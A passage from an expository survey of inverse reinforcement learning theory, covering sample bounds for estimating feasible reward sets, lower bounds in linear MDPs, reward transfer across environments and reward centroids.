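The first term averages over the places that the behaviour policy visits. The second can use the largest gap because both sets already account for knowing nothing about unvisited actions. Dividing by $M$, the largest absolute value of any entry in either reward, allows the paper to work with unbounded rewards, since multiplying both rewards by 100, for example, doesn't change the distance.

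If the behaviour policy can visit $Z$ combinations of state, action and stage, and at most $S_{\max}$ states at any one stage, the number of its trajectories that IRLO needs is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3Z\log\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\right)+\frac{\log\frac1\delta}{\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_{\min}}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any of the $Z$ combinations. Since $Z$ can be as large as $SAH$, the main term can grow as $H^4$. The extra factor of $\log(1/\delta)$ is there because the learner doesn't control how often each combination comes up.

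The last term accounts for the rare state from the start of this section, because the learner has to see every combination at least once to know which ones the behaviour policy visits. With $\delta=0.01$, this term is about 460 trajectories if the rarest combination has probability 0.01, and about 4.6 million if it has probability $10^{-6}$. The expert's dataset must satisfy a similar condition, but its size doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Averaging still helps, because the rare combination adds a fixed number of trajectories instead of multiplying the main term. If the base distance used the largest gap at each stage instead, the bound would have $H/\rho_{\min}$ in place of $Z$.

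### What pessimism guarantees

IRLO's estimated sets can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that in the two-outcome example the behaviour policy has tried $a_1$ a thousand times and reached $s_+$ 580 times. Both of IRLO's sets then use a tilt of 0.08. If $s_+$ has reward 1 and $s_-$ has reward $-1$, IRLO accepts any reward under which $a_0$ earns at least 0.16 more than $a_1$. The true minimum is 0.2, so some of the accepted rewards do not make the expert optimal.

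PIRLO, the pessimistic version of the algorithm, takes the intersection and the union over every transition model plausible given the data, including those that differ from the observed frequencies. In the example, Hoeffding's inequality puts the tilt between about 0.03 and 0.13 with 99% confidence. The estimated sub-feasible set then requires $a_0$ to earn at least 0.26 more than $a_1$, and the super-feasible set at least 0.06 more. The true requirement of 0.2 lies between them.

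In general, PIRLO guarantees that

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^\cap\ \subseteq\ \mathcal{R}\ \subseteq\ \widehat{\mathcal{R}}^\cup$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any amount of data. The paper calls this property inclusion monotonicity. A reward from the smaller estimated set makes the expert exactly optimal, and a reward outside the larger one certainly does not. An algorithm could satisfy this trivially by returning the empty set and the set of all rewards, so PIRLO also has to meet the accuracy requirement for both sets.

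Zhao and colleagues apply pessimism by lowering individual rewards, whereas Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli leave the rewards unchanged and adjust which ones belong to each set. Zhao and colleagues' penalty never shrinks for an action that the behaviour policy never tries, so even unlimited data may not recover the exact map.

It is hard to check exactly whether a reward belongs to PIRLO's sets, because the same unknown transition probabilities affect the values of both the expert's action and its alternatives. The paper makes the check efficient by letting the two sides of each comparison use different plausible models. For the smaller set, the lowest plausible value of the expert's action must be at least the highest plausible value of every alternative. Using different models shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one, so the inclusions still hold.

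The guarantee requires more data. PIRLO's bound has an additional term of order

$$\frac{H^6\log\frac1\delta}{\rho^E_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\right),$$

where $\rho^E_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any combination that the expert also visits. A rare state on the expert's path can therefore multiply the cost of accuracy, which it does not do for IRLO. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove no lower bounds for the offline problem, so it is unknown whether this cost is necessary.

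They suggest using PIRLO to check rewards from other sources, such as another IRL algorithm's output or a handwritten reward, and they try this on highway-driving data. The check has three possible results: the reward fits the expert's behaviour, it does not fit, or the data are insufficient to tell.

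## Why does the exact set become unlearnable in large state spaces?

All of the sample bounds so far grow with the number of states, $S$. That is acceptable for a small grid, but not for driving a car or flying a helicopter, where positions and speeds vary continuously. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, and theorists usually address it by assuming that all states share a small number of features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even under this assumption, a learner needs a number of expert queries proportional to $S$ to estimate the feasible set.

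### Linear MDPs

A linear MDP comes with a known feature map $\phi$, which describes each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers. The transition probabilities and rewards are both linear in these features:

$$p_h(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_h(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h.$$

The learner does not know the weights $\mu_h(s')$ and $\theta_h$. A problem with few states is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so $d=SA$. The assumption is useful when $d$ is much smaller than $SA$.

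Substituting both formulas into the Bellman equation shows why it helps. For any policy $\pi$,

$$Q^\pi_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\Big(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\Big).$$

The bracket is a list of $d$ numbers that does not depend on $s$ or $a$. A learner that knows these numbers can compute the value of every action in every state, including states it has never seen. With 50 features, it must estimate 50 numbers per stage, whether there are a thousand states or $10^{20}$. It needs only the effect of the transition probabilities on value functions, not the individual probabilities.

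*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used this to analyse an algorithm that estimates the weights by least squares and adds a bonus for actions whose features it has rarely seen. Compared with an optimal policy, the algorithm loses a total reward of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, a rate that does not depend on $S$ or $A$.

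### One deviating state

The hard problem for IRL has one stage, two actions and $S$ equally likely starting states. Its single feature is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in every state, so a linear reward gives $a_1$ the same value $\theta$ in every state and gives $a_2$ zero.

Consider $S+1$ possible experts, all deterministic. Expert 0 plays $a_1$ in every state. Expert $i$ plays $a_2$ in state $s_i$ and $a_1$ in all the others. Expert 0 is optimal if $\theta\ge0$. Expert $i$ also needs $\theta\le0$, because of what it does in $s_i$. The feasible sets are

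$$\mathcal{R}_0:\ 0\le\theta\le1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{R}_i:\ \theta=0.$$

The reward with $\theta=1$ is at distance 1 from the zero reward, even under $d^F$, which weights errors by how often a policy could encounter them. So a single state out of $S$ moves the feasible set by 1.

Suppose a learner can ask for the expert's action in any state it likes, and that it is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC for some $\varepsilon<1/2$. Let $B$ be the event that its estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{R}_0$. This event has probability at least $1-\delta$ if the learner faces expert 0, and at most $\delta$ if it faces expert $i$, since no estimate can be within $\varepsilon$ of both sets. The two experts give identical answers until the learner queries $s_i$. Writing $P_0$ and $P_i$ for the probabilities under each expert,

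$$\delta\ \ge\ P_i(B)\ \ge\ P_0(B\text{ and no query at }s_i)\ \ge\ P_0(\text{no query at }s_i)-\delta.$$

So a learner that faces expert 0 must query $s_i$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This holds for each of the $S$ states, and adding up the probabilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}_0[\tau^E]\ \ge\ (1-2\delta)\,S,$$

where $\tau^E$ is the number of expert queries. With a million states and $\delta=0.01$, the learner needs at least 980,000.

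*Reward Compatibility* states the bound as $S$, which is slightly too high for a learner that randomises. Such a learner could make no queries with probability $2\delta$ and choose between the two sets by a fair coin toss, and otherwise query every state. It would fail with probability at most $\delta$ and make $(1-2\delta)S$ queries on average. The 2024 theorem also allows any $\varepsilon$ below 1, but this construction requires $\varepsilon<1/2$, because the interval from 0 to $1/2$ is within $1/2$ of both sets.

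The same argument applies to a continuous state space if we divide it into $S$ regions of equal probability and let the expert deviate in one of them. Since $S$ can be as large as we like, no finite number of queries is enough for every expert.

### What the linear structure leaves out

The linear assumption constrains the transitions and the reward, but not the expert's policy. Jin and colleagues point out that it differs from assuming a linear policy. Leaving the policy unconstrained does not matter in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the learner computes its own policy from the estimated values. In IRL, however, the expert's policy is part of the data, and knowing what the expert does in one state may reveal nothing about what the expert does in the next.

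Assuming that the expert is optimal for a linear reward does constrain its policy. In the hard problem, an expert that prefers either of the two actions would play it in every state, so one query would reveal which action it prefers. Only an expert that is indifferent between them, with $\theta=0$, could deviate in a single state.

Excluding indifferent experts does not solve the problem when there are three features. Place an even number of states at equal angles $t_1,\dots,t_S$ around a circle. Let $a_1$ have features proportional to $(1,\cos t,\sin t)$ in the state at angle $t$, and let $a_2$ have features of zero. Suppose expert $i$'s reward for $a_1$ is proportional to

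$$c-\cos(t-t_i),\qquad \cos(2\pi/S)<c<1.$$

This is negative at $s_i$ and positive in every other state, so expert $i$ strictly prefers $a_2$ in $s_i$ and $a_1$ elsewhere. Expert 0 strictly prefers $a_1$ everywhere, for instance because $a_1$ always has reward 1. The feasible sets of the two experts are still at least $1/2$ apart. Any reward that explains expert $i$ gives $a_1$ at most 0 in $s_i$ and at most 1 in the opposite state. For a linear reward, the average of these two values equals the average over the whole circle, so the average reward of $a_1$ is at most $1/2$, while under expert 0's reward it is 1. The argument above gives the same bound of $(1-2\delta)S$ for any $\varepsilon<1/4$.

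In this example, expert $i$'s preference in $s_i$ is extremely weak when there are many states. Requiring a minimum strength of preference would rule out the example, but that adds an assumption about the expert.

### When only the zero reward is left

A few inconsistent choices can reduce the feasible set to a single reward. Suppose a reward gives weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to the speed and comfort of a driver's actions. In one state, the driver chooses an action that is faster than the alternative and equally comfortable, so $w_1\ge0$. In a second state, the driver's action is more comfortable and equally fast, so $w_2\ge0$. These two observations leave a quarter of all directions for the weights. In a third state, the driver's action is slower and less comfortable than the alternative, by the same amount in each feature, so $w_1+w_2\le0$, which together with the first two constraints forces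 both weights to be zero.

For a general statement, take the difference $\phi(s,a^E)-\phi(s,a)$ between the features of an action that the expert plays and those of an alternative. Let $w_h$ be the weights of the optimal Q-function at stage $h$. The expert is optimal from the start if and only if

$$w_h\cdot\bigl(\phi(s,a^E)-\phi(s,a)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0$$

for every such pair of actions in every state that the expert visits. (In a continuous space, exceptions with total probability zero are harmless.) Geometrically, all the differences at a stage must lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, or on the hyperplane itself. If no such hyperplane exists at any stage, every $w_h$ is zero, and the only feasible reward is zero everywhere.

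Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli state this result with a different condition that is not correct in general. They put the features of all the expert's actions at a stage in one set and those of all other actions in another, and claim that only the zero reward remains if no hyperplane separates these two sets at any stage. But the expert's action only has to beat the alternatives in the same state. For example, suppose there is one stage, one feature and two states. The feature is $1/3$ for the expert's action and 0 for the alternative in the first state, and 1 and $2/3$ respectively in the second. No single threshold separates $\{1/3,1\}$ from $\{0,2/3\}$, yet any positive weight makes the expert optimal in both states.

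Their example is valid under either condition. An expert plays $a_1$ in two states. If the feature is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in both states, every weight $\theta\ge0$ is feasible. If the feature is instead 1 for $a_2$ and 0 for $a_1$ in the second state, the first state requires $\theta\ge0$ and the second requires $\theta\le0$, so only $\theta=0$ is feasible. They conclude that the feasible set is "unstable" because changing the expert's action in one state can turn a continuum of feasible rewards into a single one or the reverse, and the lower bound relies on this instability.

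### If the learner knows the expert's policy

The dependence on $S$ disappears if the learner knows the expert's policy and which states the expert visits. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli give an algorithm for this case that needs at most

$$\frac{H^5d}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when $\varepsilon$ is small. It needs only a forward model of the environment.

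The algorithm first collects data about all the feature directions the agent can reach, using a reward-free exploration routine from *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022). It then estimates the transition model $\hat p$ by least squares and returns the feasible set for $\hat p$ and the known policy.

As in problems with few states, each feasible reward is matched to a reward in the estimated set that has the same optimal values $V^*$ under the estimated transition probabilities. The two rewards differ by $|(\hat p_h-p_h)V^*_{h+1}(s,a)|$, so the estimate has to be accurate for every value function that a linear reward can produce. Each of these functions has the form $\max_a\phi(s,a)\cdot w$ and so depends on only $d$ numbers. The $d$ in the bracket comes from covering this family, just as the $S$ in the earlier bounds came from covering all functions of the state. The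 other factor of $d$ comes from the number of feature directions to explore.

*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* also includes a lower bound of order $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ for finding a good policy when the reward is known. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to prepare for every reward therefore grows with no higher power of $d$ than the number needed for a known reward. With unstructured states, by contrast, preparing for every reward increases the number of samples by a factor of $S$.

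The restriction to small $\varepsilon$ is severe because the theorem leaves out a second term in the proof, of order $H^6d^{9/2}\log^4(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. With 10 features, 10 stages and $\delta=0.01$, and ignoring constants, this term is larger than the one the theorem keeps unless $\varepsilon$ is below about one in a million. When less accuracy is needed, an older exploration routine gives a better bound, of order $H^6d^3\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

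### Assuming that similar states are alike

If distance between states is defined, a learner might try to query a few states and extrapolate to their neighbours. The appendix to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* tests two assumptions of this kind.

The first is that the features of each action change gradually from state to state:

$$\|\phi(s,a)-\phi(s',a)\|\ \le\ L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

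Requiring the features to be smooth doesn't help, because the features in the first hard problem are the same in every state. They satisfy the smoothness condition for any $L$, and the learner still needs a number of queries proportional to $S$. Smooth features imply that nearby states have similar Q-functions, but not that the expert acts similarly in them.

The second assumption concerns the features of the action that the expert plays:

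$$\|\phi(s,\pi^E_h(s))-\phi(s',\pi^E_h(s'))\|\ \le\ L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

This does work if different actions have clearly different features. Let $\Delta$ be smaller than the smallest non-zero distance between the features of two actions in the same state. The learner queries enough states that every state is within $\Delta/(2L)$ of a queried one. For any other state $s$, it takes the nearest queried state $s'$ and chooses an action whose features in $s$ are within $\Delta/2$ of those of the expert's action in $s'$. The expert's action in $s$ meets this condition by assumption. Any other action that meets it has features within $\Delta$ of those of the expert's action in $s$, so the features must be identical. The learner therefore recovers the expert's policy exactly, except that it can't distinguish between actions with identical features.

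The number of queries now depends on how many such neighbourhoods it takes to cover the state space. If the radius is 0.1 and the states fill an interval of length 1, five queries per stage are enough. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the number rises to $5^{10}$ per stage, or nearly 10 million.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli find this result unsatisfactory because $\Delta$ may have to be zero in an infinite state space and because the assumption merely lets the learner reproduce the expert's policy. The assumption is also very restrictive in continuous problems. If the state space is an interval and each action's features vary continuously, an expert can never switch between actions with different features. Just before and just after a switch, the features of the two chosen actions would have to be almost equal, but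 they must differ by more than $\Delta$.

### Beyond linear MDPs

The lower bound also holds for several broader classes in reinforcement learning theory, such as problems with low Bellman rank or low eluder dimension. These classes contain all linear MDPs, as *Reward Compatibility* notes, so their worst case is at least as bad.

Linear mixture MDPs are a separate class, in which the transition model is an unknown weighted combination of known models and rewards are unrestricted. *Reward Compatibility* sketches a proof that the learner needs at least $S$ expert queries here too. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and the distance $d^F$, the bound is slightly lower, at $(1-2\varepsilon)S$ queries when $\delta<1/2$, but still proportional to $S$. It is lower because the learner can correct for a mistake in one state by changing the reward only there, so in a one-stage problem each missed state moves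 the set by just $1/S$. But if the expert's action in each state is an independent coin toss, the learner can't infer the actions in unqueried states from the others. Two experts that differ in every unqueried state have feasible sets at least as far apart as the fraction of states left unqueried. If that fraction exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the learner fails at least half the time, which is more than $\delta$ allows.

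The same paper extends the theorem for linear MDPs to suboptimal experts, whose loss lies in a known range. That result is weaker than it looks, because the proof only requires the feasible sets to differ, not to be far apart. Suppose the expert's loss can be up to 0.01 and there are 1,000 states. In the one-feature problem, expert 0 allows $\theta$ from $-0.01$ to 1, and expert $i$ allows $\theta$ from about $-0.01001$ to 1. The learner only has to tell these experts apart if its estimate must be accurate to within about $0.000005$.

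Other recent work on large state spaces has a different target, usually a single reward, and often models the expert differently. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) studies an expert that maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times a bonus for randomness. This expert plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, so its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. If $\lambda=0.1$ and the expert chooses between two actions 73% to 27%, their Q-values differ by about 0.1. Many rewards still fit this behaviour, and the paper selects one by least squares. Its error bounds depend on the complexity of the class of policies that the expert might follow, the kind of structure that linear MDPs lack.

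*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a similar model of the expert and selects one reward with a normalisation rule. The learner estimates the policy by classification and the Q-function by regression, and the error bound has a separate term for each.

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) still assumes an optimal expert and allows continuous states and actions. It describes the exact feasible set, for costs instead of rewards, but does not estimate all of it. Its method looks for one combination of known basis functions that satisfies the optimality conditions to within an error $\varepsilon$. Under the resulting cost, the expert is within $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal, or $11\varepsilon$ when $\gamma=0.9$. A normalisation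 rule excludes constant costs.

### A set that nobody can list

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli also object that the feasible set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can output them all. This practical problem is separate from the number of samples. The algorithm for a known expert policy needs few samples in the sense of the theorem, but nobody can run it as written because its last step returns a continuum of rewards. The set is also a continuum in a problem with two states, where few samples are enough.

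A program can avoid the practical problem by checking individual rewards on request, as the offline algorithm IRLO does, but this does not reduce the number of samples needed. In the one-feature problem, a learner that only has to decide whether $\theta=1$ is feasible must still query nearly every state, because a single deviation makes the answer no. Yet when $\theta=1$, an expert that deviates in one state out of a million loses only a millionth of a unit of reward on average. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no answer with reward compatibility, a graded score given by how far the expert falls short of optimal under a reward. By that score, $\theta=1$ fits the deviating expert almost as well as it fits one that never deviates.

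## Does an accurate set tell us which reward to use?

Suppose a learner has met the Hausdorff requirement, so its estimated set is within $\varepsilon$ of the true feasible set. The estimate then contains a reward that differs from the expert's own by at most $\varepsilon$ in every entry, but the learner cannot tell which one it is. A user who picks a reward from the estimate knows only that it is within $\varepsilon$ of some feasible reward, and feasible rewards can differ greatly. For any expert, the reward of 1 everywhere and the reward of $-1$ everywhere are both feasible, and they are 2 apart, the largest distance possible. More data cannot remove this ambiguity, which remains even if the learner knows the set exactly.

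In the expert's own environment, the choice of reward may not matter, since any feasible reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one will train an agent to copy the expert. The choice matters most when the environment changes.

### Two rewards that disagree

A cyclist can take a coast road to a bakery or an inland road to a bank. The cyclist takes the coast road. Let $x$ be the reward for riding the coast road minus that for riding the inland road, and let $y$ be the reward for reaching the bakery minus that for reaching the bank. The cyclist makes no further choices on arrival, so taking the coast road is optimal exactly when $x+y\ge0$.

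One feasible reward gives 1 to the coast road and 0 to everything else, so the cyclist likes the view. Another gives the 1 to the bakery instead, so the cyclist likes bread. Suppose roadworks swap the destinations. The coast road is then better by $x-y$, which is 1 for the cyclist who likes the view and $-1$ for the one who likes bread. An agent trained on the wrong reward takes the wrong road and loses 1, even if the learner made no statistical error.

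### What the 2021 paper proves about transfer

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues studied this problem in a 2021 paper. Their learner observes a deterministic expert in a source environment and has a generative model of that environment. An agent will then use the recovered reward in a target environment with the same states and actions. The learner knows the target's transition probabilities and discount factor $\gamma'$.

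Suppose an IRL algorithm selects a reward $\check r$ from the estimated set, and some truly feasible reward $r$ has optimal Q-values within $\varepsilon$ of those of $\check r$ in the target. Then every policy that is optimal for $r$ in the target loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma')$ under $\check r$. With $\gamma'=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the loss is at most 0.1. The sample bound for uniform sampling ensures that such an $r$ exists with high probability.

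To connect this with the expert, the paper assumes that the policy the expert would play in the target is optimal there under every reward that is feasible in the source. That policy is then nearly optimal under $\check r$. But a policy that is nearly optimal under $\check r$ may still be bad, because many bad policies are nearly optimal when $\check r$ is close to zero.

The assumption is very strong. One feasible reward gives 0 to each action the expert plays and $-1$ to all others. In any target environment, the best policy for this reward is to copy the expert in every state. If the expert's target policy must also be optimal for this reward, it must be the same as the source policy. The assumption therefore holds only where copying the expert would have worked anyway. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues consider it unavoidable in their setting, and name two ways around it: observing the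 expert in several environments, or assuming that the expert's action probabilities depend on its Q-values.

Their experiment compares transferring a recovered reward with copying a policy. An obstacle in the middle of a $3\times3$ grid throws the agent back with probability 0.8 in the source and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the targets. The copied policy does worse as the target becomes less like the source, while the recovered reward leads to an optimal policy. The reward probably transfers because all rewards in the experiment depend only on the state, which excludes any reward for imitating the expert's actions. The same restriction would settle the cyclist's case by setting $x=0$ and leaving only $y\ge0$, so an agent should switch to the inland road when the bakery moves there.

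### Guarantees for a fixed selection rule

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli left open how a guarantee on the set relates to a guarantee on the single reward that a fixed rule selects, such as maximum margin or maximum entropy. Part of the answer is straightforward if the rule selects the reward with the highest score, and changing every entry of a reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes its score by at most $L\varepsilon$. The best score in the estimated set is then within $L\varepsilon$ of the best score in the true set.

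The selected reward can still be far from the one that the rule would select from the true set. In the two-outcome example from earlier sections, suppose the rule selects the most far-sighted explanation, in which the expert gives up the most immediate reward by choosing $a_0$. If the tilt is 0.001, the rule gives reward $-1$ to $s_+$ and 1 to $s_-$. If the learner estimates the tilt as $-0.001$, the rule swaps these rewards. The selected rewards are then 2 apart, although the two feasible sets are only about 0.002 apart.

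Other rules are stable. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues use a form of maximum margin that maximizes the smallest gap between the expert's action and any alternative. Suppose the expert is deterministic, every state has at least two actions, and rewards can be any numbers in $[-1,1]$. At the last stage, no gap can exceed 2, and a gap of 2 requires a reward of 1 for the expert's action and $-1$ for the others. All states then have the same value at that stage, so what happens next doesn't affect any comparison between actions one stage earlier, and the same argument applies there. The rule therefore selects the reward that gives 1 to the expert's actions and $-1$ to all others, whatever the transition probabilities. A learner that uses this rule only needs to find out what the expert does, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of the whole set. The reward it selects trains an agent to copy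 the expert in any environment.

With state-only rewards, this rule does depend on the transition probabilities, and a slight change in an estimate can flip the selected reward. A rule's behavior therefore depends on both its criterion and the rewards it can choose from. In the 2021 experiments on random problems, maximum margin, maximum entropy and a linear rule all converged faster than picking a feasible reward at random. The paper's explanation is that random choice tends to produce rewards that discriminate less between actions.

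### Preparing for the worst reward

Instead of choosing a reward first, a user can choose a policy that does tolerably well under all feasible rewards. This is the approach of Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For planning in a target environment, they select the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\bigl(J^*(r)-J^\pi(r)\bigr),$$

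where $J^\pi(r)$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in the target and $J^*(r)$ is the highest that any policy can achieve there. They call the minimum the "uninformativeness" of the data for that purpose.

For the cyclist after the roadworks, with rewards in $[-1,1]$, the coast road can be worse than the inland road by as much as 4, when $x=-2$ and $y=2$, or better by as much as 4, when $x=2$ and $y=-2$. Both cases satisfy $x+y\ge0$. The most robust policy chooses each road half the time and loses at most 2. A planner with no demonstrations would reach the same policy, so the observed choice does not reduce the worst-case loss.

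A guarantee on the whole set is useful here. If the target is known, any policy's worst-case loss over the estimated set is within $2H\varepsilon$ of its worst-case loss over the true set, by the same reasoning that gives the factor of $2H$ for the policy loss. A user can decide from the estimate whether a policy is safe to deploy, without knowing which reward is the expert's.

This approach requires finding the worst reward, which means maximising a convex function. That is hard in general, and the resulting policy may be too cautious. If the user wants a reward instead of a policy, the most robust choice may lie outside the feasible set.

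### The average of the feasible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose minimising the average loss instead of the worst. They give each feasible reward $r$ a weight $w(r)$. Writing $V^\pi(r)$ for the expected discounted reward of $\pi$ in the target, the weighted loss of $\pi'$ is

$$\int w(r)\Bigl(\max_\pi V^\pi(r)-V^{\pi'}(r)\Bigr)dr\ =\ \text{constant}-V^{\pi'}\!\left(\int w(r)\,r\,dr\right).$$

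The first term does not depend on $\pi'$, and the second is linear in the reward. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as planning once with the average reward. This still holds if the target limits the agent's total cost. If all rewards in a bounded part $X$ of the feasible set have equal weight, the average reward is the centroid

$$C(X)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}\int_X r\,dr.$$

The set has to be bounded for the integral to be finite. Lazzati and Metelli show that keeping only the rewards with entries in $[-1,1]$ favours some policies, because they are optimal for a larger volume of rewards than others. They instead bound values and advantages. They keep a reward whose optimal policy is $\pi$ if its values lie between $-C_1k_\pi$ and $C_1k_\pi$ and every action that $\pi$ doesn't play has an advantage of at least $-C_2$. The factor $k_\pi$ compensates for how the transition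 probabilities stretch volumes, so that every deterministic policy is optimal for the same volume of rewards.

The explicit formula for feasible rewards then gives the centroid almost at once. The values are spread evenly around zero, so the shaping terms average to zero. The fines are spread evenly between 0 and $C_2$, so they average to $C_2/2$. In a state that the expert never visits, each of the $A$ actions is the best one for an equal share of the rewards. After rescaling, which does not affect the ranking of policies, the centroid is

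$$\bar r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and plays } a \text{ there,}\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and does not play } a \text{ there,}\\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visits } s.\end{cases}$$

If the expert visits every state, this is the maximum-margin reward described above, apart from the rescaling.

Lazzati and Metelli derive similar formulas for experts that randomise. For an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the centroid is $\log\pi^E(a|s)$, so an action the expert plays 73% of the time has reward $-0.31$ and one it plays 27% of the time has reward $-1.31$. They acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine discussed this reward in 2017 and found that it can cause errors in new environments.

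### Samples and simulations

For a deterministic expert, the learner can compute the centroid from demonstrations alone, because the formula does not contain the transition probabilities. It only has to see each state on the expert's path at least once, so rarely visited states determine the cost. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest probability, among these states, that a trajectory reaches the state within its $H$ steps. If the expert visits $S_E$ states, then

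$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(S_E/\delta)}{p_{\min}}$$

trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The theorem also requires $H\ge S$, which ensures that $p_{\min}$ is positive.) With 34 states and $\delta=0.01$, this is 163 trajectories if $p_{\min}=0.05$ and 8.1 million if $p_{\min}=10^{-6}$.

Randomising experts are much more expensive because the learner has to estimate their action probabilities. For the reward $\log\pi^E(a|s)$, the bound is

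$$N\ \ge\ \frac{16\log^2(4SA/\delta)}{p_{\min}\,\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is a known lower limit on the probability of any action. With 34 states, 5 actions, $\delta=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and both minimum probabilities equal to 0.05, this comes to 79 million trajectories.

The simulations use a $10\times10$ grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the target, every move takes the agent in the opposite direction. A deterministic expert with discount factor 0.7 moves right for a few steps and stops. Lazzati and Metelli compute its centroid exactly, plan with it in targets with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95, and compare the resulting policy with one that matches the expert's state–action frequencies as closely as the target allows. The two policies look similar because both steer the agent towards repeating the expert's actions in the cells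 where the expert took them, although the centroid weights all visited cells equally and the matching policy gives more weight to those the expert visited more. A randomising expert with discount factor 0.9 gives similar results in targets with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.99.

These comparisons show how the method behaves, but they don't show whether it achieves what the expert would want. If the expert chose "right" to reach a certain cell, an agent that repeats "right" in the target environment will move away from that cell.

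### How much the average depends on the weights

In the cyclist's case, the answer depends entirely on how the rewards are weighted:

| Weights | Average of $x-y$ | Best road after the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded values and fines | Positive | Coast |
| Equal weight for all rewards in $[-1,1]$ | Zero | Either |
| Equal weight for state-only rewards in $[-1,1]$ | Negative | Inland |

The first row applies Lazzati and Metelli's construction to two stages. The fine for taking the inland road is $x+y$, which is positive on average, while $y$ averages to zero. In the second row, $x$ and $y$ are interchangeable in the condition $x+y\ge0$, so their averages are equal. In the third row, $x$ is zero and $y$ is never negative.

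All three weightings are unbiased in Lazzati and Metelli's sense, because each road is optimal for half of the rewards before the cyclist chooses. Being unbiased between policies is therefore not enough to determine the average. This property also applies only to the source environment, and Lazzati and Metelli show that it may fail in the target.

Their average leads to imitation because the shaping terms cancel. The demonstrations contain no information about shaping, but shaping can change which policy is best once the dynamics change. Averaging it to zero assumes that the expert values its actions for their own sake. That may be sensible for a driver's habit of signalling before a turn, but it is a poor assumption for the choice of route.

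### The whole set or a single target

The main argument for estimating the whole set is that the user can decide later what to do with it. The same estimate can serve many target environments, and it shows when feasible rewards imply different behavior in one of them. Picking a single reward hides these differences. However, estimating the whole set requires the extra factor of $S$ in the number of samples, and in large state spaces the exact set is impractical to obtain, which motivated *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*.

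A learner with a narrower goal can use fewer samples. TRAVEL, the second algorithm of Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, fixes a rule for selecting a reward, then samples actions less often the worse they are under the selected reward. In a test with 6 states and 10 actions, it led to a near-optimal policy with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed. The centroid needs even fewer because it ignores the transition probabilities, but this saving comes from assuming what the expert would do elsewhere.

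We can instead answer that question with better data. If the cyclist switches to the inland road after the roadworks, then $x-y\le0$, and that choice is optimal under every remaining reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from several experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Their algorithm searches for one reward that minimises the experts' total loss, and it has a finite-sample guarantee. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics in which to observe the expert, assuming that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert randomises in a known way.

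What to estimate therefore depends on how the result will be used. An agent that will work in the expert's own environment can learn the expert's policy directly. If the agent will work in a different environment that is already known, one demonstration under suitably different dynamics can be more useful than any number of samples from the original environment. Estimating the whole set makes most sense when the user does not yet know where the reward will be used, or needs a limit on how badly a policy could perform.
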